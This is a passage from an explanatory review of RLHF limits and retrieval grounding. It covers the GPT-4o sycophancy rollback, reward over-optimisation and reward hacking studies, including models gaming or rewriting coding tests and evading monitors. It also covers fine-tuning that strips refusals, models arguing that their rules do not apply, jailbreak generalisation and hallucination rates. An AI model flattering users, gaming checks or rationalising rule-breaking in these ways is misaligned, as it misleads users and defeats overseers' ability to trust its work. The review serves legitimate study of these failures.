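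### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem in ChatGPT, a very widely used product. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

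OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

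OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, but some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction half a point above flattery, while user ratings score flattery one point above the correction. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction leads by 0.2 points. If they make up 40%, flattery leads by 0.1 points, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

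OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and decided to go ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve.

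OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its account is an early assessment by the company responsible and includes no figures for how much sycophancy increased or how many people it affected.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Over-optimisation can happen even if raters have no bias towards agreement. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and misjudges some answers. Training a generative model to score well on it then makes the overrated answers more common.

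Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored its answers with the large one, treating that score as the true one.

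The smaller reward model's score kept rising. The true score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed

true score = d · (a − b · d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

true score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the data it learned from. With best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Since the KL divergence is d², the improvement is gone when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

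Random error accounts for part of this pattern. If a score equals true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring answers tend to have both high quality and noise in their favor. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. But under the usual assumptions about noise, true quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly, so such noise can't explain the fall in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For such answers, superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

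Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. The KL penalty did not change the true score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

These experiments used GPT-3-era models and replaced the human raters with a large reward model that always ranked the same pair of responses the same way. Human raters are biased and contradict one another, so a reward model trained on their judgments has all the errors found in these experiments, plus others.

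Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for the length of answers, which these methods readily exploit, did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

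### Cheating on the measure

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers examples such as padding answers, inventing a chain of reasoning after the fact and rewriting the tests that grade a program. They hypothesise that these all happen because a reward reduces many qualities to one number. A valid proof and a convincing fake may then get the same score, and the fake may be easier to produce. The hypothesis helps organise the examples, but almost any failure would fit it.

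Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, which removes the rater's opinion from the reward. The model can still exploit gaps in the check. In one experiment by Beigi and colleagues, models could see the tests for a coding task and either solve the problem or write code that merely passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests from 4% to 57%. The model also solved more problems on a set of hidden tests, so a developer who looked only at those results would have seen an improvement.

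*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed for reward hacking in which models began to cheat at about the point where their genuine performance levelled off or started to drop. This suggests that models become more likely to cheat when honest improvement gets hard. If so, developers should expect more cheating on difficult tasks, where people also find it hardest to check the work.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from experiments in simple grid worlds that reward hacking is a structural result of optimising an imperfect measure with a capable model, and that ordinary improvements to the training algorithm may not fix it. It is much less clear how often reward hacking happens in leading commercial models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, notes that the reported cases come from particular tasks and set-ups and cannot be used to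 estimate how common it is.

A stronger KL penalty reduces hacking but also limits learning. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an unrestrained model learned to write its own test function, which always passes, to go with a wrong solution, and did so in 49.8% of its answers. Increasing the penalty suppressed this behavior, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so the penalty had mostly prevented the model from learning.

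Beigi and colleagues tried to separate the cheating from the learning. They trained one model to find flaws in a reward model, and a classifier, the auditor, to recognise the resulting answers. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. During ordinary training, the auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

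| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With KL penalty | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Hidden coding tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |

The reward model's activations apparently contain information that its score leaves out. In a set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89. The auditor gave the genuine answers 0.89 and the exploitative ones 0.21.

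This is encouraging for sycophancy, which returned almost to its starting level, but gaming of the tests remained almost five times as common as before training. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals and another full round of training. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not correct faults in the preference data, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

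### Whether the habit spreads

Cheating on a coding exercise does little harm by itself, but it would matter much more if learning to cheat there also made a model deceptive or malicious elsewhere. Models trained to write insecure code have shown a similar effect, called emergent misalignment.

There is fairly good evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks. The models in *Countdown-Code* went on to cheat on other coding benchmarks, though less often on the harder one, probably because cheating was also harder there. Beigi and colleagues found that cheating also spread to a less similar behavior. When a model learned to game coding tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded agreement. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of gaming tests, from 4.2% to 28.3%. However, Beigi and colleagues trained these models expressly to exploit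 a reward model and escape detection, so ordinary training may produce less spread.

The results are weaker for broader misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and found no misaligned answers on their main test. But an internal feature that they associate with toxic personas became more active, and they suggest that this increase might serve as an early warning.

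Teaching a model good principles does not prevent it from later learning to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They did this with synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. They then trained both this version and the original in coding environments that rewarded cheating.

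The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The version with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward it for following the constitution made no difference. It cheated less than the original on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding exercises, so some of the earlier training survived. But automated monitors caught a smaller share of its cheating than of the original's. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's principles may be one factor in incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke rules they had noted in their own reasoning.

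### How deep refusals go

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that begins "I cannot" will almost certainly continue as a refusal. Training can therefore produce a refusal by changing the probabilities of only the first few tokens.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models. On harmful requests, the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. When given the opening words of a refusal, a base model usually completed the refusal, despite having had no safety training. Safety training therefore does little to return a model to a refusal once its answer has started badly. Training on examples that start badly and then return to a refusal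 made a model more robust.

Ulurmak and Kurban urge caution about the wider claim that safety training changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations mostly intact. They treat it as a hypothesis whose support depends on the model and the experiment. Reasoning models may also behave differently, since they can reason about a request at length before starting to answer.

Shallow refusals would help to explain why companies can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it to their own business. They often do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often their own. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers that was not chosen to remove refusals. The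 rate of harmful answers on their test still rose from about 5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to 16% for a small Llama 2 chat model. When the model does as the user asks in every example, the training does nothing to maintain refusals, and changes to the first few words of an answer are easy to undo.

Mixing safety examples into the customer's data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Both models are old, so the percentages don't apply to current products. But a model's published safety results come from tests done before the customer's fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes a model needs to run the safety tests again.

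More recent evidence on whether good behaviour survives further training is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues review work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly after more reinforcement learning for capability. Other studies found that some benefits of early alignment training disappeared during later training, or that a small amount of conflicting data erased them.

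Refusals can disappear quickly when someone sets out to remove them. In one experiment, researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests disguised in one particular form and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 training steps, the share of disguised requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%. For a version with a constitution, the share was 60% at that point, but it reached about the same level as the original after 120 steps. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well, so the rule did not cause the delay.

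The training also led the models to justify their harmful answers. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the version with the constitution generated an argument that its rules did not apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The original did this for 34%. Reminding the model of its constitution did not restore the refusals. This is a problem for methods that teach a model to reason about a written policy, because the model can also use that reasoning to justify breaking the policy. But Khursheed and colleagues deliberately trained the models to stop refusing, so their results do not show how often customers would do so by accident.

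### Requests unlike the training data

Refusal training covers a much narrower range of inputs than a model's initial training, so a model may understand a request in a form that never appeared among the examples of what to refuse. In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalisation. They also describe competing objectives, in which the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse.

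Attackers exploit both weaknesses. In the tests by Khursheed and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of the reworded requests and none of the plain ones, even before the researchers changed the model. A score close to 100% on plain harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to someone trying to get around its training. Developers can add a new form of request to the training data only after somebody has found it.

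A model that refused unfamiliar requests by default would refuse many harmless ones. Broad training makes a model useful for tasks its developer never thought of, but also makes it impossible to list in advance every way of asking for something dangerous.

### The dispute over RLHF as safety work

Researchers disagree about whether work on RLHF should count as safety research. Some think it makes commercial products pleasant to use while hiding deeper problems, and others think it is a necessary first step towards controlling more capable systems.

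Casper, Davies, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue against relying on feedback training in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They distinguish faults that better engineering could fix from limits of the method itself. For example, a company can hire more careful raters, but people cannot reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and they approve of some answers that mislead them. A single reward function also cannot represent a population whose members want different things. Casper and colleagues want developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards rather than abandon it, and to disclose enough about their training for outsiders to audit it.

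Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, defended research on the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He agreed that RLHF would not be adequate for much more capable systems, partly because people would struggle to evaluate what those systems do. But he argued that it is hard to make progress on the difficult version of the problem before trying the simple one, and that proposals for better oversight need many of the same methods. In debate, for instance, two models argue for opposing answers so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too hard, and training the models to debate well still requires learning from the person's verdicts.

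He also thought that RLHF had sped up AI development only modestly, since companies would have found other ways to make their models usable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion that followed. He believed that ChatGPT's success had drawn much money and competition into the field, and that RLHF deserved a substantial part of the blame. It is difficult to establish what would have happened without RLHF. The InstructGPT results give Habryka some support, because raters clearly preferred the feedback-trained models to GPT-3. But a company could have trained a chatbot on good example conversations alone, and the raters' preferences do not show how well that chatbot would have sold.

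Later experiments tested more directly how well people judge difficult work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at persuading people that it had succeeded. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. This confirms one of the limits that Casper and colleagues had described. It is also a reason to do the research on oversight that Christiano wanted RLHF to lead to, and a reason for developers not to stop at RLHF.

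In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani, Krause and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual goals of feedback training are vague and conflict with one another, and that a system's safety also depends on the institutions and people around it. Shapira and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from their work on sycophancy. They see their result as support for feedback from written rules or AI judges, because the bias comes from human preferences.

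Wang and colleagues doubt that replacing human raters with an AI judge or automatic checks removes the underlying problem. An AI judge has blind spots that the model in training can learn to exploit, and an automatic check on the final result doesn't assess how the model reached it. On the evidence so far, they are probably right, at least about automatic checks, since models often learned to game coding tests that involved no human opinion. Replacing human raters may well reduce flattery, but developers still have to look for whatever the new source of feedback rewards by mistake.

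## How grounding ties an answer to sources

Training on feedback can make a model more careful with facts, but it is a poor way to teach it new facts. Grounding instead puts those facts in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. How much grounding helps depends on why a model makes things up when it has no sources.

### Why models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

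"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors to a base model's training. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. Because the training text is full of birthdays, a model that imitates it well will often produce a plausible date for a birthday it hasn't learned.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is telling valid statements from false ones. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random false ones. Any language model can take the test if it accepts each statement whose probability, according to the model, is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

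error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated at the threshold, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. So if a model has a 50% error rate at recognising certain people's birthdays, nearly all the birthdays it states for them will be wrong.

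As a rough prediction, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many things turn up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The prediction assumes the training text contains no errors, so real error rates may be higher.

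A program could avoid hallucinating entirely by looking up answers in a fixed list and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could teach a language model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that such training works poorly because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score.

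OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess then earns on average

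p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The argument is more convincing about how these errors arise than about why they persist. Evaluations influence what developers train for, but OpenAI acknowledges that they "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the benchmarks would change the models.

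Retrieval works best for arbitrary facts like birthdays, because it puts them in the prompt. It does not help a model that miscounts the letters in a word.

### From documents to passages

Willison's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* uses an example from Anthropic to show how retrieval can fail at the first step. An analyst asks a company's assistant for ACME Corp's revenue growth in the second quarter of 2023, and the answer is somewhere in a large collection of financial filings.

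Before anyone asks a question, the application splits each document into short passages, because a whole document would take up too much of the prompt and cover too many subjects to match one question well. But splitting can remove information that a search needs. For example, the passage with the answer might read "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which includes neither the company's name nor the date. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* proposes having a language model add a short note to each passage on where it comes from.

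Next, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It does the same to the question. Its training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions, and the application compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in the question's vector q by the matching number in the passage's vector d and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the question's vector is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6. The application keeps the passages with the highest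 scores.

A passage with a high score resembles the question but may not contain the answer. A passage about another company's growth in the same quarter could easily outrank the right one. *ELITE* (2025) reports a test of common embedding models on questions about novels, using real clues and irrelevant ones that copied the question's sentence structure. All but one of the models tended to score the irrelevant clues higher.

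Using one vector per text also limits which groups of passages a search can return, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove. Suppose users may need any group of k passages out of n. For each group, there must be a question vector that scores every member at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. The question vectors for two different groups must then be at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many of them. It follows that

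C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups and d is the number of numbers in each vector. With a score gap of 0.2 and a million passages, a search needs at least 52 dimensions to be able to return any group of 10, and 3,296 to return any group of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

The real requirement is higher than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without requiring them to represent language, they needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 passages, compared with the formula's minimum of 4. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) likewise treats geometric capacity as only an upper limit on what an embedding model can do.

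This limit matters little for the ACME question, which needs only one passage. The formula requires just 6 dimensions to retrieve one passage from a million. Users also never ask for most of the possible groups. But the limit is a concern for questions that combine many conditions. Leading embedding models failed even on a simple dataset that Weller and colleagues built from sentences about who likes what.

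Many applications therefore add a keyword search, which ranks exact matches on words such as "ACME" higher. They may also use a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each of the best candidates and reorders them. This is more accurate than comparing vectors made separately, but too slow for a whole collection.

Anthropic measured how often relevant passages were missing from the top 20 results. BestHub's *How Contextual Retrieval Slashes RAG Failures by Up to 67%* gives the averages:

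| Method | Missing from the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Vectors only | 5.7% |
| With notes added to the passages | 3.7% |
| With notes and keyword search | 2.9% |
| With notes, keyword search and reranking | 1.9% |

Anthropic produced these results itself, on collections it chose. An application that puts only the top five passages in the prompt will miss more.

### When the passages are not enough

The application then adds the best passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them. Microsoft suggests telling the model that it must always search the relevant documents when a user wants information, even if it could answer without searching. Any instructions an attacker has hidden in a passage also enter the prompt.

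A passage can be highly relevant to a question without containing the information needed to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A passage explaining that error 404 means a server cannot find a page is on topic but doesn't answer the question, while a passage that places Room 404 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient.

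*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question, so an application can check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer. The paper's best automated rater, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%.

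They used this rater on three sets of questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the passages were insufficient 55.4% of the time, even though the dataset comes with its own passages. The share of questions with sufficient passages rose modestly when the text limit went from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000.

Ideally, a model would decline to answer when its passages are insufficient and it doesn't otherwise know the answer. This is called abstention. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less once they had passages:

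| | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Fewer abstentions are good if the passages supply the missing answers, and overall accuracy did improve. But Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no passages and 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. Part of that increase may be because questions with insufficient passages are harder. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may also make a model more confident.

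Blocking the answer whenever the passages are insufficient would block many correct answers along with the wrong ones. The leading models in the study were right 35–62% of the time with insufficient passages. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the model filled a gap with something it had learned in training.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model used both to predict errors, and the application answered only when the predicted risk was low enough. Among the questions it answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2–10%. The developer can choose the threshold, so a medical tool might answer fewer questions than a trivia game to be more accurate.

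Training models to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. All these results come from 2024 models, and later ones may abstain more readily, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA.

### Using and citing the passages

Sufficient passages don't guarantee a correct answer either. Joren and colleagues found that models given sufficient passages usually answered incorrectly more often than they abstained. In some cases, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or got the arithmetic wrong.

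What a model learned in training can also conflict with the passages. If its training text contained an early estimate of 2% for ACME's growth, it may answer 2% even though the filing in the prompt gives 3%. Conversely, Joren and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024) on questions that models answered correctly from memory but could get wrong when the retrieved text changed. A developer who grounds a model in company records generally wants it to follow the records over what it learned in training, but this also makes the model more vulnerable to errors in them.

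Citations are supposed to let the reader check the answer. A model usually generates citations the same way as the rest of its text, so the cited passage isn't necessarily where the claim came from. One question in the study by Joren and colleagues was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so a model had to supply the role from memory. If it cited one of those passages, a reader who checked it would not find the role there.

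A model can also answer from memory and then cite a passage that supports the claim, which is harder to notice. The answer is correct for now, but it may stay the same after somebody updates the document. A developer can test for this by changing the fact in the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Automated checks

Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied sources support an answer's claims. An automated checker compares the finished answer with those sources and flags claims that lack support. Many checkers use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

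Joren and colleagues tested one such model, TRUE-NLI, on their 115 cases by having it check whether the passages supported the known correct answer. Its results matched the human labels 83% of the time. When it found support, it was right in 94% of cases, but it missed 27% of the passages that people had judged sufficient. Some of those misses may have occurred because people judged whether the passages supported any plausible answer, while TRUE-NLI checked only for the known correct one.

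A check on the answer also needs access to the passages. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models whose final check decides whether to release each answer. Its decisions were right 96.0% of the time with the retrieved evidence and 69.5% without it. A checker without the evidence can still flag an implausible answer, but it cannot verify that a plausible one came from the documents.

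Even a checker that is 96% accurate raises many false alarms when most answers are grounded. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are ungrounded and the checker is right 96% of the time on both kinds. It catches 48 of the 50 but also flags 38 of the 950 grounded answers, so 44% of its warnings are mistaken. An application that blocks every flagged answer would lose those 38 grounded answers too.

### Grounded but false

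An answer can be grounded and still be wrong. The "Page Not Found" question is an example, though apparently an unintended one. A model that reads the passage about Room 404 and answers "CERN" has faithfully used a passage that contains enough to answer the question, and a groundedness checker should approve the answer. But Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has dismissed the story as a myth. The code belongs to a numbered series in which a first digit of 4 marks an error in the request.

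Joren and colleagues count passages as sufficient even if the answer they contain is wrong, because an application has no correct answer to compare them with when a user asks a question. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, similarly uses a framework in which a fact is whatever belongs to the body of documents that the training text came from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true.

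Sources can also become outdated. Rashtchian and Juan mention a test question about how many food allergens must be labelled in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023, but a model grounded in an older page would faithfully answer eight.

Live web search, a form of grounding that uses the web as its collection, can help with outdated sources. The model writes search queries, the application fetches the results, and the model answers from those pages. This provides recent information without anyone having to maintain a collection, but the developer gives up control over what the sources contain and can't correct their errors the way a company can correct its own handbook. Kalai and colleagues add that search does not remove the incentive to guess when it finds no clear answer.

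### Multiplying the steps

Small failure rates add up across these steps. Suppose an application finds the right passage for 90% of questions. In 95% of those cases, the model uses the passage faithfully, and in 97% of the cases where it does so, the passage is correct. The share of questions that pass all three steps is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.829

or about 83%. To reach 95% with three equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

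The 83% leaves out what the model does with the 10% of questions for which the search fails. The next table shows some possibilities, counting every unfaithful answer as wrong:

| When the right passage is missing, the model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| always abstains | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| always answers and is right half the time | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| always answers and is right a tenth of the time | 84% | 16% | 0% |

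If a developer measured only the share of correct answers, abstaining would look like the worst policy, although it produces the fewest wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem in benchmarks.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on the questions that passed the previous step. A developer who measures retrieval on one set of questions and faithfulness on another can get a misleading product, since difficult questions may be more likely to fail both steps.

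Questions that need several passages are harder still. If each of two passages has an independent 90% chance of being found, the search will find both only 81% of the time. Sometimes the application cannot look for the second passage until it has read the first. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of someone who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents contain only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database.

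Google's system deals with this by searching repeatedly. After each search, a model compares the passages and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and requests another search if necessary. On a test of 824 questions, many of which required several facts, the system answered 90.1% correctly when it also had to choose the right collection out of four. Google ran this test itself and used a language model to grade the answers. It also reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over ordinary retrieval on factual tests. More searching raises the chance of finding the right passages, but a system that stops once it has enough information to answer may still have taken that information from a false source.

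## How often grounded systems are still wrong

To find out how accurate a finished product is, someone has to ask it questions and check the answers. Researchers, journalists and fact-checkers have done this in law, news and medicine, and the error rates they found vary widely.

### Legal research

Law should suit grounding, because a legal database is a curated collection of authoritative texts. LexisNexis advertised legal citations free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) by putting 202 questions to three commercial tools and grading the answers by hand. Some questions had a false premise, and others depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support what it said.

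On a test of about 200 legal questions, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which left it fewer chances to be wrong. GPT-4, with no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. With a sample this size, a measured rate of 17% could mean a true rate from 12% to 23%, but the gap between the Lexis and Westlaw tools is too large to be chance.

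All of these products date from 2024. The *Vals Legal AI Report* on legal research, published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI, compared newer tools with lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT came within a few points of the specialised tools. The score combines accuracy with the quality of the sources and other factors, so it can't be used as a hallucination rate. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part, so it is unclear how much their tools have improved.

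### News

News is harder to ground because the facts keep changing and the web holds many versions of them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests together with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded nearly 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity:

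| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

All four percentages describe the same answers, so a reporter could truthfully give the failure rate as 81% or 20%. Gemini also raises the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to an EBU press release (2025). If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

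The graders worked for broadcasters, which compete with AI assistants for audiences, and distinguishing minor problems from significant ones takes judgement. But *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a separate test in Poland in January 2026. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026).

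In a newer study, the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. Forum AI also claimed that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, a much broader test. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* notes that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the rates also include that model's mistakes.

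Forum AI found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Few readers would notice these errors, since only 4% of people in a 2026 survey said they often or always click through to a chatbot's sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims already circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some came after Full Fact had published a correction, so a model can miss an accurate source even when one is available. Because Full Fact deliberately chose difficult subjects, the count doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong in general.

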